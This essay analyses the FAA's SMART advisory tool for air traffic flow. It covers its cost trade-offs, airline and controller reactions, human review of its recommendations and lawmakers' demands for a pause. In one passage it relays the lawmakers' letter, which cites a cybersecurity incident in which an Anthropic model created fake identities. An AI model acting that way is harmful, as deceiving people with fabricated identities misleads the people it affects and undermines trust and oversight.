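Suppose three flights, A, B and C, are all due to enter one sector at 5:00. Each takes 15 minutes to cross it, and a storm has left room for only one aircraft at a time. Each flight can enter on time, wait at its departure gate for 15 or 30 minutes, or fly around the sector. Flight A is an Airbus A320, for which Cook and Tanner estimate that a 15-minute wait costs €450. The other costs are invented, and for simplicity a 30-minute wait costs twice as much as a 15-minute one.

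| Flight | Enter at 5:00 | Enter at 5:15 | Enter at 5:30 | Fly around |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €0 | €450 | €900 | €500 |
| B | €0 | €300 | €600 | €700 |
| C | €0 | €600 | €1,200 | €900 |

With four options for each of three flights, there are 64 possible plans, of which 30 would put two or more aircraft in the sector at once. The cheapest of the remaining 34 sends A around the sector (€500), lets C enter on time (€0) and holds B for 15 minutes (€300), for a total of €800.

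If managers instead let the flights through in alphabetical order, B would wait 15 minutes and C 30, at a cost of €1,500. The best order without a detour is C, A, B, which would cost €1,050. So choosing the best order saves €450, and allowing a detour saves another €250.

The plan with the lowest total cost is not the best plan for every airline. If A's airline declines the detour and the FAA goes back to the best order for waiting, A waits 15 minutes at a cost of €450, which saves its airline €50. But B then waits 30 minutes instead of 15, and the total cost rises by €250. Airlines can decline SMART's reroutes, and a tool that minimizes total cost may recommend changes that some of them have good reason to refuse. Its designers could limit how much of the cost any one airline has to bear, but the resulting plan would be somewhat more expensive overall.

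The right recommendation also depends on costs that the FAA may not know. A flight full of connecting passengers is more expensive to delay than a half-empty one, and the airline knows much more about this than the FAA does. If the software gives every minute of delay the same value, it can recommend holding the wrong flight.

Errors in the capacity forecast matter too. If the sector could take two aircraft at 5:00, A and C could both go on time and the plan would cost €300. If the storm never arrives, the whole €800 is wasted. But suppose the FAA waits for a better forecast and the storm does come. If the three flights are already in the air and sorting them out costs €2,000, acting early at €800 is cheaper on average only if the chance of a storm is above 40 percent. A planning tool therefore needs to estimate probabilities well, not just predict the most likely outcome.

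Three flights are easy to plan by hand, but with four options for each of 45,000 daily flights, the number of possible national plans has more than 27,000 digits. Optimization software typically starts by solving an easier version of the problem that allows fractions. The solution sets a limit on how good any plan can be, which the software uses to discard large groups of plans without examining them one by one. It can also leave flights unchanged if they never come near a crowded sector.

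### What Flyways does for dispatchers

ASI's Flyways works on a smaller version of this problem. Alaska Airlines became its first airline user in 2021, and Delta and United have since adopted it, Rose reports. The software combines data on traffic, wind and weather, predicts how conditions will change during a flight, and suggests routes that may be more efficient. Dispatchers can try alternatives on the screen before choosing one. Alaska credits it with saving time and fuel.

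ASI's chief executive, Phillip Buckendorf, said one of the hardest things was that users who had made decisions from static displays for 10 or 20 years now had to make them from a prediction. Bret Peyton, who manages Alaska's operations control, said it took a while to convince the airline's dispatchers that Flyways was an aid that would not "run rogue", but that they accepted it quickly once they saw results.

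A dispatcher using Flyways mainly needs a good route for one flight, given the other traffic and the limits the FAA has set. The FAA has to consider all the flights together, because moving one changes the room available to the others. In the three-flight example, A's dispatcher would reasonably choose the 15-minute wait over the detour, while the FAA would prefer the detour. Rose reports that skeptics wonder whether ASI's technology can scale up from airline dispatching to the whole US airspace, and this difference gives them reason to. Success at Alaska suggests that the predictions are useful and that professionals will accept them, but it is weaker evidence of how well the software balances the interests of competing airlines.

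Delta uses Flyways, and its flights in Atlanta also took SMART reroutes in November. If both products draw on the same ASI predictions, agreement between them does not give a Delta dispatcher an independent check.

### How people review a recommendation

SMART can recommend a new departure time, a different route or a better order of arrivals, according to Slashdot's *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion* (2026), which relays an Ars Technica article. Arrival order matters because a light aircraft needs a longer gap behind a heavy one to avoid its wake. If two heavy and two light aircraft alternate, with a heavy one first, controllers must leave that longer gap twice, but only once if both heavy aircraft land first.

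The FAA gave The Dallas Morning News one example of a recommendation, a shorter and faster route for a cargo flight to Dallas-Fort Worth. It did not identify the flight, so outsiders cannot compare the original route with the new one. A recommendation like this goes from the specialists in Washington through the Command Center to local managers and then the airline's dispatcher. If the managers and the dispatcher accept it, a controller clears the pilots to fly the new route and keeps the aircraft separated from others.

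Accounts differ on who makes the local decision. Ryan writes that local management decides, while Slashdot says that local air traffic controllers can accept or reject a recommendation. Both may be describing the same people, since most traffic managers are trained controllers, but Ryan's version better fits how the FAA normally divides the work. The difference matters for workload because a manager in a traffic management unit can usually take a few minutes to study a proposal, while a controller with a dozen aircraft on the radar may not have time.

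The FAA has not said what the Washington specialists check or how often they reject the software's proposals. They could be looking only for obvious mistakes, such as a route through closed airspace, or they could be analyzing the traffic and weather again themselves, which would catch more errors but take longer.

Review time is a constraint for changes close to departure, though it hardly matters for those planned a day ahead. If the specialists, the Command Center, the local facility and the dispatcher each take ten minutes in turn, a two-hour warning shrinks to 80 minutes, and the traffic and weather will have changed. The FAA says that SMART continuously updates its forecasts and recommendations, but this helps only if the reviewers see the update before they approve the old version.

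Recommendations about future timetables seem to need a different approval process. CAPA's *FAA Administrator* reports that Bedford said on 20 October that the FAA would use SMART to give airlines recommendations "on their own schedules" and reduce conflicts. He added that the agency did not intend to "nationalise" those schedules. If the tool proposed moving next spring's 5:00 departure to 5:20, the airline's planners, not the traffic manager on duty, would have to decide, after considering crews, connections and what competitors are likely to do with the vacant slot.

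## The government's case for the tool

FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford made his fullest argument for SMART in May 2026, a month before the agency chose ASI. He told a Royal Aeronautical Society audience that airlines schedule "in a chaotic way" and then ask the FAA to sort it out, according to AIN's *FAA Eyeing AI, Machine Learning To Optimize Airspace, Scheduling* (2026). He wanted software to find scheduling conflicts months ahead, when a small schedule change could still prevent them. Officials and ASI also argue that the existing airspace has spare capacity, that airlines already rely on the technology, and that people will keep making the decisions.

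### Delays that begin in the timetable

Bedford gave the example of LaGuardia, where he said seven airlines cannot all land at two in the afternoon because "there's only one runway". CAPA's *US FAA Administrator* (2026) reports that later that month he called airline scheduling "a free for all" that controllers end up sorting out.

The general point is sound, but LaGuardia is an awkward example. It has two runways, though they cross and usually only one takes arrivals. The FAA also already caps the number of flights airlines may schedule there each hour, although airlines can still bunch flights within the hour.

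The earlier example of 40 flights due at an airport that can land 30 an hour shows why airlines don't solve congestion themselves. If an airline moves the 20th flight out of the peak, that flight avoids a 9.5-minute wait. The 20 flights behind it each wait two minutes less, saving a total of 40 minutes, but many of those flights probably belong to competitors. No airline has much reason to go first, which is a good argument for having someone who can see all the schedules suggest the changes.

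It is less clear how much delay starts this way. Bedford said the FAA had a digital twin that could replay any day of the last 20 years and show where the conflicts were, so the agency should be able to measure that delay. In public, officials have mostly just asserted that there are "thousands of scheduling conflicts" a day, without defining a conflict.

Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, told Fortune that flying from Atlanta to New York takes longer now than when Delta launched the route in the 1950s (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The comparison is striking because most airliners then had propellers, but longer taxi times and indirect routes could explain the increase as well as crowded schedules.

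Airlines pad their timetables to allow for expected delays, publishing longer flight times than the trips should need. Bedford estimated that removing this padding would save about $1 billion a month in crew, fuel and maintenance costs. At Airlines for America's average cost of $100.76 a minute, that equals about seven minutes for each of the roughly 45,000 daily flights. That is a believable amount of padding, but if airlines cut it and nothing else changed, their flights would be late more often. They would save fuel only if their aircraft spent less time taxiing, circling or flying detours.

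Still, the tool would be worth buying even if it achieved only a small part of the saving Bedford described. The 12-year ASI contract costs less than one month of that saving, although the FAA pays for the contract and the airlines would receive most of the saving.

### Separate data and late corrections

The FAA is describing its own working methods when it says that it and the airlines plan from different data, but it gives no measurement of the resulting delay. The agency's 2022 count of 57 overlapping desktop and web applications does support its claim that data is scattered inside the FAA.

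Bedford said controllers' software warns them of a conflict between two aircraft up to 18 minutes ahead, but a controller who then moves one of the aircraft has "no idea" whether its new path will conflict with traffic in the next sector. The late correction may therefore create another problem a few minutes later.

The 18-minute figure describes a tool for keeping aircraft separated, so comparing SMART with that tool overstates the advance. SMART has to improve on TFMS, the FAA's existing system for managing traffic flow, which already looks hours ahead.

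Bedford contrasted the FAA's "blunt force" approach to delays at O'Hare with finding trouble spots three months ahead and shifting a few flights. Officials have not published a comparison of what early and late changes cost. Cook and Tanner found that a minute in the air costs an airline more than a minute at the gate, which supports part of Bedford's argument, but only for changes made on the day of the flight.

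A better reason to act months ahead is that a timetable planner can move some flights earlier, while a ground delay program can only make them later. In the 40-flight example, if the planner spaces the arrivals two minutes apart and starts the sequence about ten minutes early, no flight moves by more than ten minutes. The changes add up to 200 minutes, compared with 390 minutes of waiting, and passengers know the new times when they buy their tickets. This works only if the airport has room just before and after the peak.

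### Room in the sky

In its June announcement, the FAA said that current operations fail to use "large amounts of available airspace". It gave no figure, so this claim is also unsupported. Duffy said in August that if there are safe paths through bad weather, the FAA can open them to airlines, according to Flying Magazine's *Newark Airport Gets New Radar, but DOT Seeks $10B for Additional Upgrades* (2026). Bedford added that the agency would close airspace only when it "absolutely" had to.

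This is plausible for storms. Managers who can't tell where the gaps will be have to leave a wide margin, and a better forecast would let them use some of it.

However, a sector with plenty of space between aircraft can still be full, because its controller cannot safely handle any more. Bedford himself said in May that in many cases the constraint is the airport, including its taxiways and gates. If an airport can land only 30 flights an hour, better routes will not raise that limit. The claim about unused airspace therefore supports rerouting flights around storms and busy sectors, but rerouting would do little to shorten the queue at LaGuardia.

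Bedford also argued that modern software is essential to handling long-term growth in air travel. He said the FAA expects annual passenger numbers to double from one billion to two billion over the next two decades. That is growth of about 3.5 percent a year. Software might help the airspace keep up for a while, but serving most of those passengers will also require runways and gates.

### What "commercially proven" covers

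Buckendorf's claim that the technology is commercially proven rests on Flyways, which ASI built in close cooperation with Alaska Airlines. Alaska says Flyways saves it tens of thousands of hours in the air and about a million gallons of fuel a year, Rose reports. Those figures are the closest this part of the case comes to a measurement, but they come from a customer that helped develop the product.

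The figures for time and fuel saved are also hard to reconcile. A Boeing 737, Alaska's main jet, burns very roughly 800 gallons an hour, so a million gallons would last about 1,250 flying hours. Even 20,000 hours would be 16 times that. Perhaps the hours cover several years, or perhaps some flights saved time by flying faster, which uses more fuel. Spread over a year of Alaska's 1,500 daily flights, the fuel saving is less than two gallons per flight.

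Whichever figures are right, they are for Flyways, not SMART. In August Duffy said that savings elsewhere in the modernization had let his department start developing SMART. The department planned to test a "portion" of the system in September and deploy all of it by spring. SMART may well contain proven parts, but officials described the complete system as unfinished six weeks before the launch.

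Bedford gave one number for the new technology, saying that the digital twins built by all three bidders represented how the airspace works "at about a 96% confidence level". The meaning of that figure depends on what the bidders compared. They could have checked the positions of aircraft, their arrival times or the number in each sector. They may also have been reproducing past days, which is much easier than predicting future ones. If 96 percent meant the share of flights that a twin got right, it would get about 1,800 flights a day wrong.

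### From an earlier warning to a shorter delay

Even if all of this is right, seeing a conflict earlier reduces delays only if the forecast proves correct and someone accepts the change.

Suppose SMART flags 100 conflicts. Each would cause 30 minutes of delay if it happened, and moving one flight by five minutes would prevent it. Suppose also that each move counts as five minutes lost, whether or not the conflict was real, and that airlines are equally likely to accept good and bad advice.

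| Forecasts that hold | Changes accepted | Delay if nobody acts (minutes) | Net saving (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 3,000 | 2,500 |
| 70% | 60% | 2,100 | 960 |
| 70% | 20% | 2,100 | 320 |
| 20% | 60% | 600 | 60 |

The government's case can hold even when many forecasts are wrong, because the change is so small. Acting on the advice is worthwhile as long as more than one forecast in six holds. For a 20-minute move to prevent the same 30-minute delay, two forecasts in three would have to hold. A weak long-range forecast can therefore justify moving a departure slightly, but not rearranging an airline's afternoon schedule.

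Getting the tool accepted looks like the harder problem. Bedford said in May that "we have to change behavior", including that of the airlines. At first, the airlines worried that the FAA wanted to do their scheduling for them, which officials denied. Days before the launch, airlines still could not find out whether they could opt out, according to Raw Story's *Mass airline 'freak out' revealed after Trump FAA's spiffy new tool* (2026), which cites Politico.

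Airlines have a reason to accept a shorter route because they keep the time and fuel it saves. But when an airline moves a flight out of the peak, most of the benefit goes to other flights, and a competitor could schedule a new flight in the vacated slot unless the FAA limits the total. The high acceptance of reroutes in Atlanta on 4 November is therefore weak evidence of whether airlines will change their timetables, which is where Bedford's argument began.

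### People decide, and the AI is "dumb"

The government responds to safety concerns by saying that SMART only gives advice. At the launch, the FAA said that the tool could not replace controllers or take control of an aircraft, according to Slashdot. In May, when ASI and Thales were still competing for the project, both companies also said that it would not take over controllers' second-by-second decisions, as Ogozalek and Pawlyk (2026) report in *How the FAA wants to use artificial intelligence*.

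These statements have been consistent since spring, but they describe how the FAA intends people to use the tool and don't measure risk. The conclusion that the added risk is low also depends on reviewers catching bad recommendations. Bedford said in May that he wanted to reduce controllers' workload so they could "manage more traffic, not less". If he succeeds, SMART will affect how many aircraft they handle, even though it never instructs pilots.

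On 13 October, as news spread that lawmakers wanted a pause, Duffy went further, telling Fox Business that the tool was essentially "dumb AI" and that controllers would always control the airspace (Shepardson, 2026, *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool*). Public anxiety about AI was already rising when Buckendorf explained the software to NPR two weeks earlier (Rose, 2026, *Do AI and air traffic control mix?*).

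Duffy had made the same point more carefully in September. He told an AI association's dinner that the modernization would be driven "not by the most complicated AI" but by AI that gives controllers information (Ryan, 2026, *Duffy*). He also distinguished this kind of AI from the advanced general-purpose models that have caused wider concern. He seems to have used "dumb" to mean narrow in purpose and unable to act on its own, rather than inaccurate.

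The distinction is reasonable, and it answers one of the lawmakers' worries. Their letter cites recent cybersecurity incidents involving AI, including one in which an Anthropic model created fake identities. A program that only predicts traffic and ranks routes has no obvious way to do anything like that. But even a simple model will give bad advice if it overestimates how many aircraft a sector can take in a storm.

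Outsiders also can't confirm that SMART is as simple as Duffy suggests. Without seeing its models, they can't tell whether any part uses a general-purpose language model, perhaps to summarize recommendations, or whether ASI retrains the software after testing it. Narrow software is usually easier to test than a general-purpose model because its developers can compare each prediction with what happened, so if Duffy's description is accurate, the FAA should find it easier to publish convincing test results.

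### Cheaper tickets and zero delays

At the launch, Duffy promised that SMART would "slash those frustrating delays", reduce stress on controllers and "lower travel prices", Ryan reported. In June, Duffy had spoken of eliminating thousands of delays and cancellations, without saying over what period. The system handles 45,000 flights a day, so this would be an enormous improvement if he meant thousands a day but a small one if he meant thousands a year.

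The promise about prices is an assertion, but Bedford's figures suggest how much fares could fall. A saving of $1 billion a month, divided among one billion passengers a year, is $12 per passenger. Fares would fall by that much only if the airlines achieved the whole saving and passed all of it on. The FAA also says SMART will create capacity for new airlines. Competition from them might lower fares more, but they would need room at the airports people want to use.

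In its fact sheet, the FAA sets its boldest goal, promising "zero delays at the start of the day", but gives no date for reaching it. The phrase probably means that each day should begin with a plan with no known overloads, since a planning tool can't prevent delays caused by afternoon thunderstorms. The agency could measure this each morning by counting how many flights exceed the capacity it expects.

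Even this narrower goal may conflict with the promise of cheaper travel. Suppose an airport can land 40 flights an hour in clear weather and 30 in low cloud. If airlines schedule 40, some flights will be delayed whenever the cloud is low. If they schedule 30, they avoid those delays but leave ten landing slots empty in every clear hour, and fewer seats at popular times would tend to raise fares.

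## What airlines and controllers support and what worries them

Airlines have publicly supported SMART since the FAA awarded the contract, but they have worried about it in private. In the FAA's June announcement, Chris Sununu, head of the trade association Airlines for America, called the program "an encouraging step forward" and said people had talked about something like it for decades. At the September launch, the association praised it as one of the boldest things the FAA had taken on in decades, according to NPR's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026).

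Delays cost airlines money, so airlines have reason to welcome almost any serious attempt to reduce them. Chris Sununu of Airlines for America was also enthusiastic about the wider modernization before the FAA had chosen a contractor. In the group's April statement, *A4A's Chris Sununu Applauds DOT's Dedication and Quick Action* (2026), he said controllers had spent 30 years keeping the system together with "little more than string and duct tape".

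His June endorsement was more specific about what airlines wanted. He said they were working closely with the FAA to ensure SMART would give them more efficient routes and more predictable information about capacity. He did not directly mention changes to airlines' timetables, which were central to Bedford's argument for the tool.

### Three months of meetings

On 18 September, three days before the launch, Politico reported that airlines were still confused about basic parts of the plan. They had met with the FAA nearly every week for about three months, according to Raw Story's summary of the report. They did not know whether they could opt out, whether controllers would use the AI, or whether airlines had to train their own staff. One industry official said people had been "freaking out".

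The airlines' main fear was that the FAA would cancel and reschedule more flights to relieve bottlenecks. Politico reported that the alarm eased after officials said they would use the tool in a limited way at first. Politico relied at least partly on unnamed officials, so it is hard to tell how many airlines shared the alarm. Its account is consistent with the trade association's praise, since an airline can want better traffic planning and still object to learning so little about it.

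Some of the confusion continued after the launch. The next day, Klawans (2026) wrote in *Concerns fly as AI is integrated into air traffic control* both that control towers were already using the tool and that officials at the Command Center would send its recommendations to the towers. In the second description, tower controllers receive advice but don't operate the software.

The FAA announced national use only seven weeks after the limited start, although Raw Story reports that Bedford had said a 90-day testing period would come before any wider rollout. His reported statement is evidence that the FAA meant the 90 days as a condition for expanding. The results published so far concern reroutes that airlines can decline, and they do not show the feared wave of cancellations.

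### What ten minutes can cost

In April, WFMD, a Maryland radio station, gave the example of moving a flight five or ten minutes earlier. That change hardly matters to a passenger taking only that flight, but it can matter a lot to an airline that sells connections.

Suppose a flight leaves a hub at 3:30 with 36 passengers connecting from three earlier flights, and the airline needs at least 35 minutes to move people and bags between aircraft.

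| Earlier flight lands | Connecting passengers | Minutes to connect if the flight leaves at 3:30 | At 3:25 | At 3:20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:40 | 12 | 50 | 45 | 40 |
| 2:50 | 15 | 40 | 35 | 30 |
| 2:55 | 9 | 35 | 30 | 25 |

If the flight leaves five minutes earlier, nine of the 36 passengers miss their connection, and if it leaves ten minutes earlier, 24 do. Moving the flight later avoids this but leaves less time for connections at the other end and before the aircraft's next trip. If the airline has scheduled 45 minutes on the ground and needs 40, a ten-minute delay makes the next departure five minutes late. The aircraft may also still be at the gate when another aircraft needs that gate. Pilots' working days are legally limited, but ten extra minutes would push only the tightest crew schedules over the limit.

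The earlier estimate was that a five-minute move is worthwhile if more than one forecast in six holds, but missed connections raise that threshold. If the moved flight carries 150 people, and nine of them miss a connection and wait two hours for the next one, the move adds 1,785 passenger-minutes of delay. Sparing another 150 people a 30-minute delay saves 4,500 passenger-minutes, so the forecast has to hold about 40 percent of the time for the move to be worthwhile.

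Airlines can avoid much of this cost if they get months of notice, because they can then move connecting flights as well, before most passengers have booked. Some tickets will already be sold, though, because large US airlines typically open bookings about 11 months before departure. Bedford's preference for early changes therefore makes sense for airlines too, provided the FAA doesn't keep revising its advice.

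### Who has to move, and who sees the data

Airlines also differ in how much they gain from moving a flight. In the 40-flight example, moving the 20th flight out of the peak saved the flights behind it 40 minutes in total. An airline that operates three-quarters of those later flights would get about 30 of those minutes, while an airline with only one would get two. A dominant hub airline therefore has a much stronger reason to accept the FAA's advice than a small competitor at the same airport.

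The choice of which flights to move could also discourage good planning. If the software selects the flights that are least disruptive to move, it will tend to pick those with generous connections and long turnarounds. An airline that leaves slack in its schedule would then make most of the changes, while a competitor with a tight schedule would keep its preferred times.

In its fact sheet, the FAA lists room for new airlines, cargo operators and "advanced air mobility aircraft", such as air taxis, among SMART's benefits. That is good for the public, but established airlines may also worry that giving up a popular time could make room for a new rival.

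Airlines publish their timetables but keep draft schedules, expected passenger numbers and the value of each connection confidential. The software could make better recommendations with this information, but an airline that supplied it would reveal which flights it most wanted to protect, and would have reason to exaggerate the cost of moving them.

ASI sells Flyways to Alaska, Delta and United and now also builds the FAA's system. An airline that competes with those three could reasonably ask what keeps its information out of the commercial product. The FAA's recommendations could also reveal an airline's plans, for example if the FAA tells one airline to avoid 5:00 next spring because of a flight that a competitor has not yet announced.

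### Who may change a schedule

US airlines generally decide when to fly. They have planned their networks commercially since the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 phased out federal control of domestic routes and fares. The FAA can delay a flight on the day because of weather or congestion, but this does not give it general control over next season's timetable.

Reagan National is an exception because federal rules dating from the late 1960s limit flights there through slots, each of which allows one takeoff or landing in a particular period, usually an hour. The basic limit is 60 slots an hour, with 37 for large airlines, 11 for commuter airlines and 12 for other flights. Congress has since allowed some extra flights. Dulles and Baltimore/Washington have no slots.

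An hourly slot still leaves an airline a good deal of freedom. It can move a flight from 5:05 to 5:15 without a different slot, but not from 5:55 to 6:05, which is in the next hour. Airlines can also bunch flights within the hour, as they can at LaGuardia.

Senator Maria Cantwell complained about this bunching at a hearing on 19 May, and Bedford agreed, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Maria Cantwell Q&A* (2026). He said traffic looked manageable hour by hour, but a 15-minute view showed 12 peak periods. He said the FAA needed to manage this itself rather than let airlines "simply schedule however they want", and that it had done the same at Chicago O'Hare. He answered "Absolutely" when Cantwell asked whether he favored slowing down flights that were too bunched.

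O'Hare is a precedent because the FAA ordered airlines there to cut flights, which it can do under its authority over the use of airspace. A 2003 law also lets the Transportation Secretary ask airlines to meet with the FAA about reducing flights at a severely congested airport. Because private talks between competitors about their schedules could violate antitrust law, each airline makes its offer to the FAA and not to its competitors, and the FAA publishes a transcript.

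CAPA reported that by October Bedford was describing a gentler role for SMART, advising airlines without trying to "nationalise" their schedules. In May, CAPA had summarized his plan as using AI to "optimise airline schedules", but in October it described the purpose as optimizing how airlines use the airspace. Both summaries are in CAPA's words, so the change may be partly editorial, but it fits the difference between Bedford's own remarks at the Senate hearing and in October.

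The October version is closer to the FAA's usual legal role, and an advisory tool could work well within that role. But an airline's freedom to refuse the advice depends on how the FAA responds. If an airline declines to move a flight and the FAA then uses SMART's analysis to justify a cap at that airport, the advice will look more like a first warning. Bedford did not rule this out in his reply. The FAA could clarify the airlines' position by saying when, if ever, it would use SMART's forecasts to support compulsory limits.

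### The controllers' union

The National Air Traffic Controllers Association (NATCA), the controllers' union, also supports modernization, but it has not endorsed SMART. At the Transportation Department's summit on 21 April, NATCA president Nick Daniels said the union was "proud to be a part of" the effort. In the same remarks, which the department published, he spoke of returning staffing to a healthy level and said that what controllers contribute "cannot be replicated".

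Daniels called new technology a "force multiplier" that would take over more of the routine work so that controllers could handle more of the critical work, Michigan Public (2026) reported. He did not expect it to compete with his members for work. He was speaking about new technology in general, and SMART had only just become public.

By the launch, the union was more distant. It told NPR that it had "not been involved in the design, testing, or implementation of SMART" and so could not comment on the tool's effect on controllers. It neither opposed nor endorsed SMART, but its members have to work with the results. NATCA represents traffic management coordinators as well as controllers, so its members include the people most likely to review SMART's advice at local facilities.

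The union has argued for years that leaving controllers out of technology programs is a mistake. NATCA (2009) told Congress in testimony on NextGen, the FAA's earlier modernization program, that GAO and the Transportation Department's inspector general had found that controller involvement prevents cost overruns and delays. Those two auditors had much less interest than the union in whether controllers were included.

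Controllers were involved in a later FAA program, Data Comm, which lets them exchange text messages with pilots instead of relying only on voice radio. NATCA (2015) reported that the system had reached 15 sites ahead of schedule, with 41 still to come, and credited a team of its members who had worked on it for several years. The union was praising its own members, and its update is not evidence of how Data Comm would have gone without them. Still, years of participation gave controllers many chances to point out problems before the equipment reached their facilities, whereas SMART went from contract to first use in 13 weeks.

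It remains unclear how much notice and training facility staff received. In April, NPR (2026) listed several open questions, including how the FAA would train controllers on a new system while they operated the current one. Ryan (2026) reports in *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout* that House Democrats were still asking for training details two weeks after the FAA announced the national extension.

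Sector controllers may need little training if they only see reroutes that a traffic manager has already approved. Traffic managers need more because they have to know when the software's advice is likely to be wrong. The specialists in Washington need the most because they work with the tool directly.

### Lighter work or more of it

Reducing controllers' workload was one of the project's original aims. ASI and Thales told Ogozalek and Pawlyk in May that the tool would make controllers' jobs easier by using airline schedules and other data to prevent congestion. This is plausible, because in the 40-flight example, controllers near the destination would have had much less to do if the ten aircraft still waiting at six o'clock had waited at their departure gates instead.

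Reviewing the advice takes time, though. Atlanta-area facilities received 58 recommendations on 4 November. If each took a manager five minutes, that would be nearly five hours of work. Several people sharing the work can manage that, but bad weather produces the most recommendations when managers are busiest. Washington Center was also eight coordinators below its authorized number in 2023.

A reroute can also move work from one controller to another. If SMART sends ten flights around a crowded sector, the controller there has fewer aircraft and the controller in the next sector has more. This helps if the second controller has time to spare. Total workload falls only if the new plan also requires fewer turns, holds and late changes. If the FAA uses that reduction to accept more flights, as Bedford has suggested, controllers could end up as busy as before.

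Whether a manager can freely reject advice also matters. The New York Times, which Klawans quotes, wrote that controllers "can choose to heed or ignore" SMART's recommendations. Cantwell described a less comfortable experience at Potomac TRACON with Time-Based Flow Management, an existing tool that helps controllers order and space arrivals.

A whistleblower had told Cantwell's office that FAA leaders instructed staff to use the tool at all times, even when they judged it unsafe because of bad weather or complex traffic. Cantwell said the whistleblower lost their duties and faced retaliation after objecting. Bedford said he had not heard of the case and invited the whistleblower to contact him. He acknowledged "culture issues" at the FAA.

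This is an allegation that a senator relayed, and it concerns different software. Cantwell also said that the National Transportation Safety Board wanted Potomac to use the tool fully, so managers had a legitimate reason to encourage it. But if the account is right, FAA staff could not always refuse to use a tool when they thought they should. Bedford first responded that SMART would "solve those issues" before the end of the year. Cantwell replied that she did not want to wait for the technology. Better software might reduce the bunching, but it would not protect an employee who objects to using it.

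### The staffing objection

Dave Riley, a former controller who retired in 2020 after more than 20 years at the FAA, told NPR that SMART would be "another tool in the toolbox". He was not worried about the AI going rogue, because controllers would still keep aircraft separated. But he doubted it would do much about the system's bigger problems, above all the shortage of controllers.

NPR reports that the FAA is still thousands of certified controllers short of full staffing and that many controllers work mandatory overtime. GAO has reported that the FAA had about 6 percent fewer controllers at the end of fiscal 2025 than in 2015, while the number of flights using the system had grown by about 10 percent. That is roughly 17 percent more flights per controller.

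Old equipment is another problem that better planning can't fix. On the day SMART launched, a circuit failed at the FAA's facility in Philadelphia. Staff tried to switch to a backup line, but a railroad construction crew had accidentally cut it. The FAA paused flights in the Northeast, including at Kennedy and LaGuardia. Bedford told reporters that the failure showed why the agency needed to replace its infrastructure, a part of the modernization that is separate from SMART.

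The critics are right that SMART does not supply controllers or cables, but that does not mean the FAA should have spent the money on controllers instead. The ASI contract averages about $73 million a year. If each controller costs roughly $200,000 in pay and benefits, that would employ about 365. Even if the shortage of "thousands" is only 2,000, this is less than a fifth of it. New controllers also typically need years of training, so the money could not have filled the gap by this fall.

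SMART could make the controller shortage somewhat less disruptive because it uses staffing data. Suppose a sector can handle 15 aircraft at a time, or 25 if it is split in two. If 25 are due and no controller is available for the second half, SMART can help managers find the ten flights that would be least disruptive to delay or reroute. With another controller on duty, all 25 could keep their original times and routes.

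## The lawmakers' case for a pause and the testing rules behind it

Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, called on the FAA to suspend SMART on the day it launched. Reagan National is in his district, and he co-chairs the bipartisan Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus. In his office's *Beyer Calls For Suspension Of AI System Deployed By FAA* (2026), he objected to the FAA using his constituents "as guinea pigs" and said he had learned that day that controllers had no say in SMART's design and no training on it before the launch.

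The FAA said the same day that its staff review every recommendation (Belmore, 2026, *Beyer calls on FAA to suspend AI-supported air traffic tool*). Both statements can be true, because staff can review a recommendation without knowing how the software produced it or when it tends to be wrong.

Beyer wanted SMART suspended at least until controllers' feedback and "independently verified stress testing" had established its safety beyond doubt. No software can be proven safe beyond doubt, but it is practical to gather both kinds of evidence he asked for. A stress test would run SMART on difficult days, with storms, missing data or a failed facility, and compare its advice with what experienced managers would have done. Bedford had said in May that the FAA could replay any day of the last 20 years, so the agency apparently had the data for such a test.

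Some of Beyer's language was too strong. He described SMART as holding "Americans' lives in its hands", though it gives pilots no instructions. He also said controllers had heard that SMART could adjust schedules and perhaps routes, but it recommends such changes and people approve them. If controllers had heard that, though, it supports his complaint that the FAA had not prepared them.

Bedford then spoke to Beyer, who by 2 October was describing "a good conversation" that had eased some of his worries (Graham, 2026, *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*). But a week later, Beyer helped lead a letter asking the FAA to stop using the tool.

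### The argument of the October letter

Six House Democrats led the letter of 9 October: Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York; April McClain Delaney, Kweisi Mfume and Sarah Elfreth of Maryland; and Beyer and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia. Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland was among the other signers. The Office of Representative Ocasio-Cortez (2026) published the text.

The lawmakers argued that the FAA should show that a new tool is safe before using it, because mistakes in air traffic control can kill people. They had seen no safety evaluation or test report, and several sources had told them that front-line safety staff learned of the launch a few days ahead or not at all. The FAA had also chosen to launch the tool in a busy region still shaken by the 2025 collision, when controllers were already overworked. The lawmakers therefore asked the FAA to pause all use of SMART until they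 could understand how the agency had made its decision and how it planned to evaluate the results.

The first point shows that the FAA had not shared test results, but it may still have had some. The lawmakers mostly allow for this in their letter, but in one place they call the new tool "untested", which they could not have known. The claim about short notice rests on unnamed sources, but it is believable because the controllers' union told NPR that it had taken no part in designing, testing or implementing SMART.

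The choice of region is harder to judge. A first trial is partly meant to find faults, and staff can deal with them more easily where traffic is simpler. The FAA could reasonably answer that crowded airspace has the most to gain from better planning. The lawmakers complained that nobody had explained the choice to local officials, and asked who had made it.

A pause in October would have done little harm. The FAA was using SMART to reroute fewer than four flights a day, so airlines would hardly have noticed. The agency could have kept the software running and compared its forecasts with actual traffic, without passing advice to the facilities. That would have preserved much of the evaluation, but it would not have shown how managers respond to the advice, which the FAA also needs to know.

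The small number of reroutes also weakens the case for urgency, because a few reviewed route changes a day expose few people to any error. The national expansion changed this by allowing many more flights to receive recommendations.

### What the lawmakers wanted to know

The letter's first questions are about testing. The lawmakers asked which AI models SMART uses, how the FAA had checked their accuracy, and how the tool performs in severe weather, with poor data or during an outage. They also asked whether the FAA had skipped or shortened any review to meet the launch date, and whether that date came from the Air Traffic Organization, the part of the FAA that runs air traffic control, or from the Transportation Department's leaders. If political leaders set the date first, reviewers may have had to fit their work into the time left. The 13 weeks between contract and launch make that a fair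 question, but they do not show that the FAA skipped or shortened any review.

The lawmakers asked what the FAA had discussed with airlines, the controllers' union and the two authorities that run the region's airports. They also asked what training staff had received, how much weight a recommendation should carry against other considerations, and whether a controller can override a recommendation after the facility's managers have accepted it.

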